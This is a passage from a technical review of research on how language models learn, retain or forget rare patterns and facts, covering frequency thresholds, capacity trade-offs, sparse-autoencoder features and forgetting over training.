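Larger models learned the tasks at lower frequencies than smaller ones did. The difference showed in both loss on the training pairs and accuracy on the held-out pairs, so the larger models had learned the rule as well as the examples. On the addition task, only the larger models showed grokking, a late jump from memorizing training examples to solving new ones, and only when the task was fairly common.

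The team also looked for the learned rule inside the models. In a model that had clearly learned the comparison task, a single direction in the first layer's activity stored the order of the 100 tokens. Changing the activity along that direction changed the model's answer as predicted in 96% of cases, so the model was using that direction to answer. The direction developed faster in larger models and in models whose training data included the task more often.

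The team inserted *n* examples every *n* batches, with *n* ranging from 1 to 100, so every run contained the same number of them. Runs with short gaps between insertions ended with almost identical loss on the task, but runs with longer gaps did worse. When *n* was 100, the larger models kept more of the improvement from each insertion.

Finally, the team measured gradients to see whether ordinary text was interfering with the task. They estimated which direction of change in a set of neurons would most improve performance on the comparison task, then used cosine similarity to compare that direction with the gradients from actual batches. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions, 0 for directions at right angles and −1 for opposite ones.

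| Model | Full batch, when it contained the task | Ordinary text only |
|---|---|---|
| 20M | Swung widely from batch to batch | 0.10 ± 0.09 |
| 300M | 0.04 ± 0.04 | Almost at right angles |
| 1B | 0.08 ± 0.02 | 0.00008 ± 0.02 |

In the 1B model, batches containing the task consistently moved the neurons slightly in the helpful direction, and ordinary text barely moved them along that direction. In the 20M model, ordinary text moved the neurons along the same direction by large and variable amounts, which Huang and colleagues attribute to random collisions.

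These measurements are weaker evidence for overwriting than the gap experiments, because a positive cosine means that a small step on ordinary text would improve performance on the rare task. The average cosine of 0.10 does show that the signal from the rare task was hard to distinguish from everything else acting on the same neurons.

Geometry may also explain part of the contrast. Random directions overlap less in a space with more dimensions, and each neuron in the 1B model's first layer has about eleven times as many input weights as one in the 20M model. If the team used the same number of neurons from each model, chance alone would make the spread about 3.3 times narrower in the larger one, and the measured spread was about 4.5 times narrower. This explanation is consistent with the theory, since having more directions available is one way that size could reduce interference. But it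 makes the cosines weak evidence of whether the larger model had learned its common tasks well enough for their gradients to weaken.

### From artificial tasks to natural text

The theory assumes that tasks share no features, but real patterns overlap. A rare fact about a chemist uses the same grammar as a common one about a footballer. In the linear network, a shared feature's utility is the sum of its utilities for each task that uses it. If the first feature of task C in the example were also the third feature of task A, its utility would be about 0.099 instead of 0.01, and the network would learn it at width 4 instead of 13. Ranking the feature by its utility for the rare task alone would therefore greatly overestimate the width needed to learn it.

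The inserted language tasks avoid this complication because their answers depend on arbitrary values that the rest of the text gives no information about. That makes them a clean test of the theory, but they are unusual because a model can use something it has already learned to pick up most rare patterns in real text.

Natural patterns can also contradict each other. Li and Sreedhar (2026), in *Natural Ungrokking*, trained a language model with 11.5 million parameters on web text and tracked how often it followed a simple rule, that the pronoun after an opening such as "Sue cried because" should be "she". By step 925, the model did so in 94% of held-out cases. By step 3,500 it almost never did, although sentences that support the rule were still in the data. The model still did well when the name was a boy's, so it could still handle such sentences, but the more common pronoun "he" had displaced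 the rule.

The same rise and fall occurred in the public checkpoints of the Pythia models. The fall was largest in the smallest model and did not occur in models with 410 million parameters or more. This supports the claim that small models lose rare patterns that larger ones keep, in a case where nobody had designed or inserted the pattern.

A second result from Li and Sreedhar fits less well with the idea that utility determines what a model keeps. If it does, making the rule more common should eventually bring it back. Li and Sreedhar added supporting sentences to the web text at up to three times the density at which the same rule survives in a collection of simple stories, but no run both recovered the rule and passed the control tests. Concentrating the extra sentences before the collapse did not work either.

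One possible reason is that the model learned the added sentences without learning to apply the rule to the different names in the test. The experiment also covers only one rule in one very small model. Huang and colleagues suggest that increasing a task's frequency might be a more efficient way to teach it than building a larger model. This worked for the tasks they inserted, but it can fail when a stronger pattern gives the opposite answer, as with the pronoun rule.

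### Very long training and early data

Huang and colleagues say they did not study over-trained models, which are trained on far more data than would make the best use of the computation, usually because a small model is cheaper to run afterwards. In their comparison task, all five model sizes saw the same data, about 45 tokens per parameter for the largest model and 30,000 for the smallest. The experiment therefore does not show how a large model would behave if it had as much training relative to its size as the smallest models did.

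Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, provide some evidence about this. They trained models with six million parameters on English for different lengths of time, then on Spanish until they reached a fixed loss. Models that had trained longer on English forgot more of it. Among models of different sizes that had reached the same loss in English, the larger ones forgot less.

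They also tried penalizing changes to the model's predictions on earlier text. With this penalty, a model trained on 20 tokens per parameter could improve in Spanish while keeping its English, but in a model trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter, every gain in one language made the other worse.

Size therefore seems to help only while a model has spare capacity. A large model trained for long enough might begin to overwrite rare patterns, as a small one does. Marek and colleagues did not test this directly, because they used small models and introduced the new data after the original training. But their experiments suggest that a forecast should account for how much of a model's capacity is already in use, as well as how many parameters it has.

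Apart from overwriting, small models may also struggle because early data makes later data harder for them to learn. Harwani and Zheng (2026) tested this in *Sequential Pretraining Favors Large Models*. They first trained networks of different widths on images with random labels, then trained them for four times as long mainly on correctly labelled ones. Small networks ended up less accurate than networks of the same size that had seen correct labels from the start. In large networks, the difference almost disappeared.

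By the end, the small networks had mostly forgotten the random labels, but the early training still held them back. Harwani and Zheng found that small networks reused many of the same neurons for the second task, while large ones relied more on different neurons. In their account, the neurons become harder to repurpose as training goes on.

They also compared language models of 100 million to a billion parameters that first trained on English with others that first trained on computer code, mathematics, German or Finnish. All of them then trained mostly on English. At every size, the models that started on something else had a higher loss on English. This comparison is less clear, because the models that started on English also saw more than twice as much of it. It also wasn't designed to isolate the effect of size, since the larger models trained on more data.

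Overwriting can erase a rare pattern that appears early in training and then becomes scarce, while the effect of early data can keep a model from learning one that appears only late. Small models are more vulnerable to both, so we can't tell which effect was responsible just from finding that a larger model learned the pattern.

### Expressive power and sample efficiency

Huang and colleagues name two other explanations for why larger models learn more. One is that a small model may lack the expressive power to represent a solution at all. That cannot be the whole explanation in their linear network, where every model could learn any one of the tasks on its own. In the earlier example, an encoder of width 12 could hold the first twelve features of task C if it trained only on that task. The limit on what the encoder can represent still matters, but it applies to the whole mixture, and competition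 between tasks determines what gets left out.

Large language models can also fail at computations they ought to be able to represent. *Physics of Language Models: Part 4.2* (2026) compares 64 models with 1.3 to 8 billion parameters, trained on one to two trillion tokens. One test used nearly the simplest possible two-step reasoning question, set out in a few short sentences. Only the largest Transformers (the standard design for language models) did better than guessing, and only slightly. This was surprising because eight billion parameters and a trillion tokens had seemed more than enough. The paper concludes that even if a network can represent a computation, training may not find it, at least not efficiently.

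The other explanation is sample efficiency. Larger models learn more from each example, so a small model might simply need more data to catch up. Huang and colleagues begin their case against this with a standard formula for a model's loss,

L = L₀ + A/P^α + B/D^β

where *P* is the number of parameters, *D* is the amount of training data, and the other symbols are constants. With unlimited data, the last term disappears but the middle one does not. With their value of 0.46 for α, a model with a tenth of the parameters is left with about 2.9 times as much of this middle term, however long it trains.

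The formula may not hold for unlimited data, and it gives only an average loss, which does not identify the patterns that the small model is missing. The training curves are better evidence. In the linear network, the tasks that did not fit made no progress in a million steps. In the language models, with one inserted example per batch, the smaller models at first improved along with the larger ones, then levelled off. At that frequency, larger models also reached a lower loss on the task for the same amount of computation.

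Sample efficiency seems to be enough to explain the difference on more common tasks. When each batch contained about 10 to 100 inserted examples, models of every size did about equally well on the inserted task if they had the same loss on ordinary text, and larger models reached that loss with less data. Smaller models did worse than larger ones at the same overall loss only when there was about one inserted example per batch.

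This helps reconcile the theory with an earlier finding. In *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) trained more than 30 models of 300 million to 32 billion parameters on the same mixture of English and Chinese text. They then tested the models on twelve sets of questions, including general knowledge, reading comprehension and school mathematics. Models with the same training loss scored nearly the same, whatever their size.

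Those tests measure broad abilities, which many parts of the training data support. A pattern that appears once in every four million tokens has almost no effect on the average loss, so two models can have the same average loss when only one has learned the pattern. Overall loss may therefore be a poor guide to rare skills even if it predicts common ones well.

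## Is there a share of the data below which nothing is learned?

If a model keeps the most useful patterns, it should learn all the facts in a large, equally useful set at almost the same point. In *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025) found such a threshold when they mixed invented biographies into web text. When the biographies made up less than a certain share of the training data, the models learned almost none of them, even if each one appeared thousands of times.

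### Biographies mixed with web text

The biographies were like those of Allen-Zhu and Li, with five random facts about each person. The web text came from FineWeb-Edu, a large collection of educational pages. The mixing ratio is the share of training tokens that comes from one source, here the biographies. To test a fact, Gu and colleagues gave the model the start of a sentence, such as a name followed by "was born in", and required its completion to match the fact exactly.

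The first experiment varied model size, using networks of 14 to 410 million parameters trained on 32 billion tokens that included biographies of 320,000 people. At each of four mixing ratios from 10% to 40%, accuracy stayed near zero up to a certain model size, then rose quickly to more than 60%. Smaller models could learn the biographies when the ratio was higher.

They then kept the model at 70 million parameters and varied the ratio, training three copies with different random seeds at each setting.

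| Mixing ratio | Mean accuracy | Standard deviation across seeds |
|---|---|---|
| 10%, 15% and 20% | 0.4% | 0.0 |
| 25% | 0.8% | 0.0 |
| 30% | 7.3% | 2.8 |
| 35% | 27.5% | 2.8 |
| 40% | 40.4% | 3.1 |
| 45% | 58.1% | 3.1 |

Random guessing scores about 0.4%, so a model could spend a fifth of its training on these people and learn almost nothing about them. The change was sharper in a 410-million-parameter model trained on biographies of 1.28 million people, where accuracy was near zero at a ratio of 30% and about 80% at 40%. Gu and colleagues saw the same pattern in short training runs of models with 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters. It also appeared in the loss on the biographies, so it isn't just a result of counting only exact matches as correct.

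Learning general rules had thresholds too. In one experiment, the rare source included worked examples of finding the slope of a line between two points. Accuracy on new problems again stayed low until the model or the mixing ratio was large enough. The models had seen less than 5% of the possible problems, so those that reached 60% accuracy must have learned a method.

### Why longer training did not help

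Gu and colleagues tested whether a low mixing ratio only slows learning by training the 70-million-parameter model sixteen times as long at a ratio of 20%. Accuracy was still near zero after each biography had appeared about 3,000 times. At a ratio of 40%, the model had reached 40% accuracy after about 400 appearances.

The larger model gave a similar result. At a ratio of 20%, it learned almost nothing from 200 appearances of each biography, while at 40% it reached 80% accuracy after about 100. The outcome therefore depends on the amount of other text in the data as well as the number of appearances.

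Gu and colleagues also measured how long the small model took to reach a given accuracy. At ratios above 40%, the time was inversely proportional to the ratio, as we would expect if only the number of appearances mattered. At lower ratios, the time grew much faster as the ratio fell. According to an exponential curve they fitted, training takes about 3.5 times as long at 30% as at 40%. At 25%, the model needed more than twice as long as the curve predicted. A model below the threshold might still learn the biographies eventually, but training could take too long to be practical.

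Changing the batch size made little difference, even though doubling it doubles the number of biographies in each gradient step. The biographies' share of the tokens mattered in these experiments, rather than their number per step. Data-poisoning experiments often show a threshold in the number of examples instead, as a later section explains.

### Packing a model like a knapsack

Gu and colleagues argue that a fully trained model divides its capacity as if solving a knapsack problem, where the goal is to fill a bag of limited size with the most valuable contents. If items can be divided, the best method is to start with whatever has the most value per unit of space. For the model, the value of storing something is how much it lowers the average loss. This is the same principle as ranking features by utility, applied to whole sources of data.

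All the biographies are equally common, so each bit of capacity used to store them lowers the loss by the same amount until the model has stored them all. Web text contains both common and rare patterns, so the first bits used on it lower the loss a lot, and each later bit lowers it less.

Suppose a model has 100 units of capacity and the biographies contain 20 units of information. The loss on the biographies is 1 if the model has learned none of them and 0 if it has learned them all, and each unit of capacity used on them lowers that loss by 0.05. The loss on web text is 10/√*m*, where *m* is the capacity used on it. When *m* is 100, one unit more or less changes this loss by about 0.005.

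If the mixing ratio is *r*, moving a small amount of capacity from web text to the biographies lowers the average loss by 0.05*r* per unit and raises it by 0.005(1 − *r*). The move is worthwhile only if

0.05*r* > 0.005(1 − *r*), or *r* > 1/11 ≈ 9.1%.

When biographies make up less than 9.1% of the data, the best model stores none of them. Above that share, capacity moves from web text to biographies until moving more would no longer lower the overall loss. Each further unit taken from web text raises the loss on web text by more than the last, reaching about 0.007 per unit when 80 units are left. The best model therefore stores all the biographies once 0.05*r* exceeds 0.007(1 − *r*), which happens at about 12.3%.

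| Mixing ratio | Share of the biographies that the best model stores |
|---|---|
| 9% | 0% |
| 10% | 34% |
| 11% | 66% |
| 12% | 93% |
| 13% | 100% |

This slope is steep but not quite a jump, and it gets steeper if the source is small compared with the model. If the biographies contained one unit of information instead of 20, the best model would go from storing none of them to storing all of them as the ratio rose from 0.498% to 0.505%.

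The argument explains how a model can fail to learn a source that would easily fit. The 320,000 biographies contain about 15 million bits. At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 70 million parameters can hold about 140 million, so the biographies would take up roughly a tenth of its capacity. The model learned almost nothing about them when they made up 20% of the training data, because web text was a better use of that capacity.

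The theory is worse at predicting how quickly accuracy rises past the threshold. If the 70-million-parameter model starts to learn the biographies at a ratio of about 25%, the same calculation with its estimated capacity suggests it should store all of them by about 30%. In the experiment, it got only 58% of the facts right at a ratio of 45%. One likely reason is that the theory describes a fully trained model, while a model just above the threshold learns very slowly.

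### Learning more by training on less

The knapsack argument implies that if a source is below the threshold, deleting part of it can make the model learn more. With the mixing ratio fixed, each remaining fact appears more often, which may be enough to make it worth storing.

Gu and colleagues tested this on the model with 410 million parameters, at a ratio of 20%. When they included all 1.28 million people, accuracy was no better than guessing. When they kept only a quarter of the people, accuracy on the full set rose to 23.5%, so the model had learned nearly everyone it had seen. Accuracy on the full set reached 39.8% with 720,000 people but fell to 1.2% with 800,000.

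In these runs, the threshold lies between 720,000 people, where each biography makes up one in 3.6 million training tokens, and 800,000, where it makes up one in 4 million. In the earlier runs with all 1.28 million people, the threshold was between mixing ratios of 30% and 40%, which correspond to one in 4.3 million and one in 3.2 million. The two ranges overlap even though the experiments varied different things, which is good evidence that each fact's share of the data determines whether the model learns it.

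The method also worked on real text, with a model that had already trained on other data. Gu and colleagues made the opening paragraphs of Wikipedia biographies 10% of the training data. They found that dropping half the people quadrupled the number of facts learned, and that adding short summaries, each with just a name, birth date and occupation, increased it by up to twenty times.

### How the threshold changes with model size

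The same argument predicts how much rarer a fact can be in a larger model. Suppose the loss on web text falls with capacity *M* as A/M^α, plus a constant. One more unit of capacity then lowers it by Aα/M^(α+1). A fact is worth storing when its share of the data is larger than this, apart from a constant factor, so the threshold share is

f ∝ 1/M^(α+1)

To test this, Gu and colleagues divided 10,000 biographies into 100 groups, made some groups much more common than others, and mixed them into web text at a ratio of 1%. For each model size, they checked the groups from most to least common until accuracy fell below 80%. The frequency at which this happened was inversely proportional to model size raised to the power of 1.152. They estimated α separately from the loss on web text and got 0.283, which predicts a power of 1.283.

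The difference is small for a modest change in model size. Making the model ten times larger lowers the threshold by a factor of 14 under the measured power and 19 under the predicted one. Making it a hundred times larger lowers the threshold by factors of about 200 and 370.

The main experiments suggest a weaker effect. The 410-million-parameter model is about six times as large as the 70-million-parameter one, so its threshold should be at least seven times lower. But the smaller model began to learn when each biography made up about one in 1.1 to 1.3 million tokens, and the larger one at about one in 3.2 to 4.3 million, which is only three or four times lower. The gap may exist because the larger model didn't train for long enough. Near its threshold, it had trained on each biography about 90 times, compared with about 250 for the smaller model.

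Gu and colleagues also used 14,000 questions about Wikidata facts to test models that others had trained. They took each topic's Wikipedia page views as a rough measure of how often it appears in training data, and estimated how popular a topic had to be for a model to reach 60% accuracy. Within the Llama 2, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2 families, this popularity threshold fell as model size grew, roughly following a power law with a different slope in each family. A single curve fitted to 30 models also predicted the thresholds of the OLMo models, which they had left out of the fit.

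The curve does give a forecast, but an imprecise one. Using it in reverse to estimate GPT-4's size from its answers gave 514 billion parameters, with a 95% confidence interval from 80 billion to 3.3 trillion.

A threshold also makes it harder to forecast from proxy runs, the smaller or shorter training runs that developers use to predict the results of larger ones. A small model's score of zero on a source gives almost no information by itself about how a larger model will do, because the source could be just below the threshold or far below it, and a slightly larger model would learn it only in the first case. Gu and colleagues avoid this problem by measuring the threshold at several model sizes, which requires a source with some facts common enough for even the small models to learn.

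### Is the threshold sharp for a single pattern?

Real sources contain facts that differ widely in frequency and difficulty. Each fact may have its own threshold, and accuracy averaged over many facts can then rise smoothly. *Neurograf v1* (2026) describes five Romanian language models, from 160 million to 6 billion parameters, trained on the same 131 billion tokens. Accuracy on a general knowledge quiz rose by about 20 percentage points for every tenfold increase in size. The three largest models scored 52%, 61% and 65%, with no sudden jump.

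Researchers can look at individual concepts with a sparse autoencoder, a small network trained on the internal activity of a larger model. It learns to rebuild that activity by combining only a few of its many units at a time. Ideally, each unit comes to represent one feature, such as a mention of a particular city. Because the number of units is limited, the autoencoder also has to leave some features out.

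Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, trained three sparse autoencoders with about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million units on Anthropic's language model Claude 3 Sonnet. Only about 12 million of the largest autoencoder's units ever became active. The team then took 100 to 200 each of chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, checked which had their own units, and counted how often each name appeared in text similar to the training data.

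Common concepts almost always had a unit, and very rare ones almost never did. The frequency at which a concept had an even chance of having a unit was slightly below one divided by the number of active units, or a little less than one in 12 million for the largest autoencoder. After adjusting for the number of active units, the curves relating a concept's frequency to its chance of having a unit were nearly the same for all three sizes. Templeton and colleagues infer that an autoencoder would need about a billion active units to have one for a concept that appears once in a billion tokens.

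The chance that a concept had a unit rose along an S-shaped curve, so the threshold was gradual. Near the middle of the curve, some concepts had units while others about as common did not. Part of this variation may be measurement error, since a count of the word "lead" includes the verb as well as the metal. The concepts may also have differed in how much they helped the autoencoder reconstruct the activity.

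These results describe what an autoencoder finds, which can be less than the model has learned. Sonnet could name all the London boroughs, but the largest autoencoder had units for only about 60% of them. An autoencoder can also represent a concept by combining several units. For example, the units for "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together identify New York City.

### How autoencoders divide their units

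Michaud, Gorton and McGrath (2025), in *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, treat the autoencoder's problem as another knapsack. If feature *i* appears with frequency pᵢ and gets nᵢ units, the total loss is

Σ pᵢLᵢ(nᵢ)

where Lᵢ(nᵢ) is the loss on that feature when it is present. In the simplest case, one unit captures a feature completely and extra units add nothing. The best autoencoder with *N* units then gives one to each of the *N* most common features. If frequencies follow a Zipf distribution, the rarest of these has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*, which fits what Templeton and colleagues found.

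Some features take many values, such as an angle that can point anywhere around a circle. An autoencoder can keep lowering its loss on such a feature by giving separate units to smaller and smaller ranges of its values. If the feature is common, this may lower the loss more than learning a new, rare feature would. In one simulation, a single common feature of this kind took up most of the units, and an autoencoder with 100 million units found only 3 million features. The team could not tell whether this happens in real models, because they did not know how common the real features are or what shapes they take. Some of their test features stopped benefiting from extra units early on, and if real features are like those, the problem may not arise.

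The training method also affects whether an autoencoder learns rare features. In *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs*, Chen, Sheen and colleagues (2025) divide the units into groups and adjust each unit to be active at a frequency set for its group. Groups that are active less often capture rarer features. They prove that a simplified version of the method recovers every feature if the data fits their statistical model. An autoencoder may therefore miss a rare feature because none of its units is active at the right frequency, even if it has enough units.

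Rare features also produce weaker learning signals. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) shows that the average update towards an isolated feature is proportional to the feature's frequency, and derives a correction that cancels this effect. A frequency threshold in a trained autoencoder can therefore result from slow learning as well as limited capacity.

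### Learning skills whole and in order

The idea that networks learn patterns one by one, from the most common to the rarest, is older than these experiments. Michaud and colleagues proposed in 2023 that predicting text depends on many separate pieces of knowledge or skill, called quanta. In their quantization model, a network either has a quantum or lacks it, and it learns the most useful quanta first. The frequency of the *k*th quantum is proportional to 1/k^(α+1).

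Under these assumptions, the loss of a network that has learned the first *n* quanta exceeds its minimum by an amount proportional to 1/*n*^α. If every quantum takes up the same number of parameters, *n* is proportional to the network's size, *N*. The rarest quantum the network can learn then has a frequency proportional to 1/*N*^(α + 1). Gu and colleagues later derived the same law for facts, without assuming that web text consists of separate skills.

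The quantization model has a second threshold, in the number of examples. If a network needs at least τ examples to learn a skill, then a network trained on *D* examples can learn only the skills that appear in at least τ/*D* of them. Making the network larger does not help it learn skills rarer than this.

Michaud and colleagues tested the idea on 500 small tasks of varying frequency. In each task, a network had to decide whether the number of ones among three particular bits was odd or even. The average loss fell smoothly as networks grew or trained on more data, but performance on each task improved abruptly, roughly from the most frequent task to the least. The order was less regular when they varied network size. They suggest that the random initialization may have affected which tasks a network learned.

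Language models only partly fit this picture. When Michaud and colleagues compared Pythia models of different sizes, they found that the loss dropped suddenly at one size on some tokens, but fell at several sizes on most. They suggest that predicting most tokens depends on many quanta, in which case each quantum could have a sharp threshold without producing a visible drop in the loss.

Later work has kept the idea of an order but changed several of the other assumptions:

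- Huang and colleagues rank patterns by utility instead of frequency alone.
- Michaud, Gorton and McGrath allow a network to keep improving on one feature, instead of either having it or lacking it.
- *The semantic landscape paradigm for neural networks* (2023) offers a related account of scaling that does not assume that frequencies follow a power law.
- *Physics of Skill Learning* (2025) changes the timing. In the quantization model, the time needed to learn a skill is proportional to one divided by its frequency. With optimizers that adapt the size of each update, the newer model has networks reach the *n*th skill after a time proportional to *n*, so rare skills arrive sooner.

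Some skills also develop in stages. *Pretraining Data Statistics Shape the Phases of Learning Entity Comparison* (2026) identifies three phases in how language models learn to compare entities, and shows through controlled experiments that the mix of training data determines which phases occur and when. A model partway through these phases could pass some tests of the skill and fail others, so classifying the skill as either learned or not learned would miss this partial progress.

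Model size also does not always determine when a skill appears. Induction heads are parts of a language model that continue a sequence by copying what followed the same sequence earlier in the text. *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining* (2025) uses the batch size and the length of the text the model reads at once to predict when these heads form. Including model size as another variable did not significantly improve the prediction. Models can use this skill in almost any text, so its share of the data may be far above the threshold for all the sizes tested.

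### Forecasting a source and forecasting its items

Suppose a developer wants to know whether a model with 4.1 billion parameters will learn a new set of biographies. In the experiments on a model with 410 million parameters, the threshold for each person was about one in 3.8 million tokens. According to the power law, the threshold should be 14 to 19 times lower in a model ten times as large, or between one in 54 million and one in 73 million.

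If each person makes up one in 10 million tokens, the small model will learn almost none of them, but the large one should learn most. At one in 60 million, the forecast is uncertain. At one in 200 million, both models will probably miss them. For these forecasts to hold, the developer would also need a similar mix of other data and enough training, since both affect the threshold.

Even an accurate forecast of this kind would not identify which people the model will learn. At a mixing ratio of 35%, the three copies of the 70-million-parameter model got about 27.5% of the facts right, and their scores differed by only a few points. All the biographies are equally common and contain the same amount of information, so storing any one of them lowers the loss by the same amount. The knapsack argument therefore cannot predict which ones the model will learn, and something other than frequency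 must determine this.

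## Why do equally rare examples fare differently?

Real texts are less uniform than Gu and colleagues' invented biographies. Two texts that appear equally often can differ in how unusual their content is and in when they appear during training, and both differences can affect whether a model memorizes them. Common examples elsewhere in the data can also help a model learn rare ones, or can overwrite what it learned from them.

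### Few copies or unusual content

People call a text rare when the training data contains few copies of it or when its content is unusual. An email thanking someone for reporting a broken heater may appear only once, yet nearly every phrase in it appears millions of times elsewhere. A poem in an invented language is unusual even if thousands of websites copy it. Removing duplicates from a dataset evens out the number of copies but leaves the differences in content.

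In *Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples*, Aparicio Rodriguez, Borovykh and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion models on artificial strings to find out whether an example's content matters when there are no duplicates. Diffusion models, best known for generating images, learn to remove noise from training examples and then create new examples starting from pure noise.

Each string began as one of six symbols. In each of four rounds, rules replaced each symbol with a pair of symbols, so the final string had 16. Every symbol had four possible replacements. In one round, some replacements were much more likely than others, so a string could consist mostly of common choices or mostly of rare ones. The rules allowed about 6.4 billion strings, and the team trained on 20,000 distinct ones.

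The models first learned the rules and produced valid new strings, then began to reproduce the training strings. At each checkpoint, the team generated 100,000 strings and recorded which training strings appeared for the first time. On average, training strings built from common choices appeared earlier.

This measure is somewhat biased toward common content, because a model that only follows the rules will also produce a common string sooner by chance. But the team found the same order in fragments of strings, using a measure that subtracts the overlap expected by chance. They also controlled the rules that generated the data, so their result is much stronger evidence than a comparison of texts found on the web.

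Equally rare examples may fare differently because common content takes fewer bits to store. Suppose the last round has eight uneven choices, each among four options with probabilities proportional to 1, 1/4, 1/9 and 1/16. The most common option then has a probability of 70% and the rarest 4.4%. A model that has learned these probabilities needs about 0.5 bits to store the most common option and 4.5 bits to store the rarest. The other choices in the string add about 17 bits, so a string takes about 21 bits if all eight uneven choices are the most common option and about 53 if all eight are the rarest. Each stored bit lowers the loss by roughly the same amount, so by the knapsack argument neither string is a better use of capacity. But if the model stores both at the same rate, it will finish the common one first.

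A dataset with many unusual examples should then take longer to memorize, and it did. The delay was longest when the uneven choices came in the first round, which determines a string's overall structure.

As the models began to memorize, they temporarily produced too many fragments built from the most common choices and too few built from rarer ones, and fewer of their strings were valid. The drop in valid strings was smaller in wider models. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues suggest that the models were reusing neurons that had supported the rarer rules. Stopping training when the loss on new strings starts to rise would usually avoid this stage.

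They found a similar order in a model trained on 10,000 photographs of celebrities, which reproduced typical pictures earlier than unusual ones. They estimated how typical each picture was from 40 labelled attributes, such as baldness. This is only a correlation, since typical pictures may differ from unusual ones in other ways, such as having more near-copies in the dataset.

### Mixed evidence from language models

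Several studies of language models have found the opposite, that unusual texts are overrepresented among the memorized ones. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues acknowledge this and leave open whether their result holds for models that predict the next token.

Part of the disagreement may come from how researchers define memorization. Unusual examples tend to get a high memorization score under Feldman's definition, because a model that has never seen them gets them wrong. A text made of stock phrases can get a low score even if the model reproduces it early in training, because the model could have predicted much of it without having seen it.

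The same problem affects a comparison by Zhang and Emami (2026) in *Memory Dial*. They trained copies of language models that differed only in how strongly the training objective favored confident predictions, which they controlled with a dial from 0 (ordinary training) to 1. They then sorted training passages into three equal groups by how common their tokens were, and measured the loss on the end of each passage given its beginning.

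| Tokens in the passage | Loss with ordinary training | Loss with the dial at 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| Common | 32.4 | 27.2 |
| In between | 31.9 | 26.6 |
| Rare | 36.8 | 29.7 |

Zhang and Emami conclude that frequent sequences are easier to memorize than rare ones. However, the middle group had the lowest loss at both settings, and the groups reflect how common the tokens are, not how many copies of each passage exist. A model can also predict passages made of common words more easily even if it has never seen them, so their lower loss isn't necessarily a sign of memorization.

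Turning up the dial lowered the loss most for passages with rare tokens, by 7.1 points compared with 5.2 for passages with common ones. That change was an intervention, whereas the difference between the groups at any one setting is only a correlation.

In *Beyond Frequency*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) studied redundancy, which is how much of a text can be worked out from the rest of it. They gave Pythia models the first half of about 10,000 passages, each 64 tokens long, and counted a passage as memorized if the model's continuation contained more than half of the pairs of adjacent tokens in the original. About 79% of the memorized passages had low redundancy.

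This figure is evidence against the diffusion experiment's result only if low redundancy is less common among passages the models had not memorized. The passages also came from real text, and websites may copy low-redundancy material, such as lists of numbers, more or less often than ordinary prose.

When the team inserted, deleted, swapped or replaced tokens in the openings, scores fell by about 0.6 for memorized passages and only 0.01 for the others. Low-redundancy passages were about twice as sensitive as high-redundancy ones. Passages with low scores had little room to fall, which could explain much of the first difference. More importantly, Zhang and colleagues changed the prompts and not the training data, so their experiment shows what a model needs to recall a passage but not what made it store the passage. Their abstract concludes that more redundant content is more memorable, which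 is the reverse of what the 79% figure suggests.

### How quickly a new fact fades

Timing is easier to study than content because researchers can insert the same text at a point of their choosing. In their 2024 experiments with invented facts, Chang and colleagues measured how quickly OLMo models lost what they had gained from each passage. They defined *R*(*t*) as the fraction of the gain in log probability that remained *t* steps after its peak, and found that it fell in a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of *t*:

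R(t₂) = R(t₁) − a × log₁₀(t₂/t₁)

For a model with seven billion parameters that had already trained on 500 billion tokens, *a* was 0.25 on passages repeated word for word, so the model lost 25 percentage points of the original gain each time the number of steps grew tenfold. According to the fitted line, about 85% of the gain remained after 10 steps, 60% after 100, and 35% after 1,000.

Chang and colleagues call this a power law, but a true power law would remove the same fraction of what was left each time. A fall from 85% to 60% would then be followed by a fall to 42%, not 35%, and the gain would never reach zero. Their straight line reaches zero after about 25,000 steps, or 105 billion tokens.

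They infer that if a fact recurs at longer intervals than this, a model can't accumulate the gains, however long it trains. Over 1.5 trillion tokens, a fact would need to appear at least about 14 times, evenly spaced. They caution that the real threshold probably varies from fact to fact. The estimate is also a long extrapolation, since they followed the models for only about 1,500 steps after the last insertion.

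Forgetting was also slower when the team reworded the passage at each exposure, with *a* falling from 0.25 to 0.21. Exact copies produced a larger immediate gain, but it faded faster, so the two methods ended up at a similar level.

Smaller batches made forgetting faster. When the team cut the batch from 2,048 sequences to 128, the estimated point of complete loss fell from 105 billion tokens to about 3 billion. Much of this difference arises because each step covers a sixteenth as many tokens. Measured in steps, the estimate fell from about 25,000 to 11,000.

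### Recent data leaves a stronger trace

If models forget steadily, they should remember the end of their training data better than the beginning. EleutherAI researchers predicted this when they built the Pythia models, but in their first tests they found that the order of the data made no difference. Later work with better methods confirmed the prediction, according to a 2026 position paper by Biderman and colleagues.

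Some of that evidence comes from *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues, 2025), which measured the probability that Pythia and OLMo models gave to as many as a million sequences from their own training data. Sequences that a model had seen later in training tended to have higher probabilities. A Pythia model trained independently on the same kind of data, in a different order, showed almost no such trend when its probabilities were compared with the first model's order.

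The developers had shuffled the data at random, so a sequence's position had nothing to do with its content. As with random assignment in a medical trial, this makes the correlation good evidence that timing caused the difference.

The effect is very small. The rank correlation between position and probability was typically between 0.001 and 0.1, where 1 would mean that later sequences always had higher probability. Even at 0.1, the later of two randomly chosen sequences would have the higher probability only about 53% of the time. Knowing when a text appeared therefore does little to help predict whether a model has memorized it. Timing matters far more for a text that appears many times and then stops appearing, like the texts that Wei and colleagues inserted only early in training.

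Traces of the training order also lasted longer than Chang and colleagues' straight line would predict. Kuditipudi and colleagues could still detect the order of the first pass through the data in two OLMo models, one after another 544 billion tokens of training and the other after another 2.3 trillion. Forgetting probably slows before the trace disappears, although what remains may be too weak to affect a model's output.

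### Are models more receptive at some stages?

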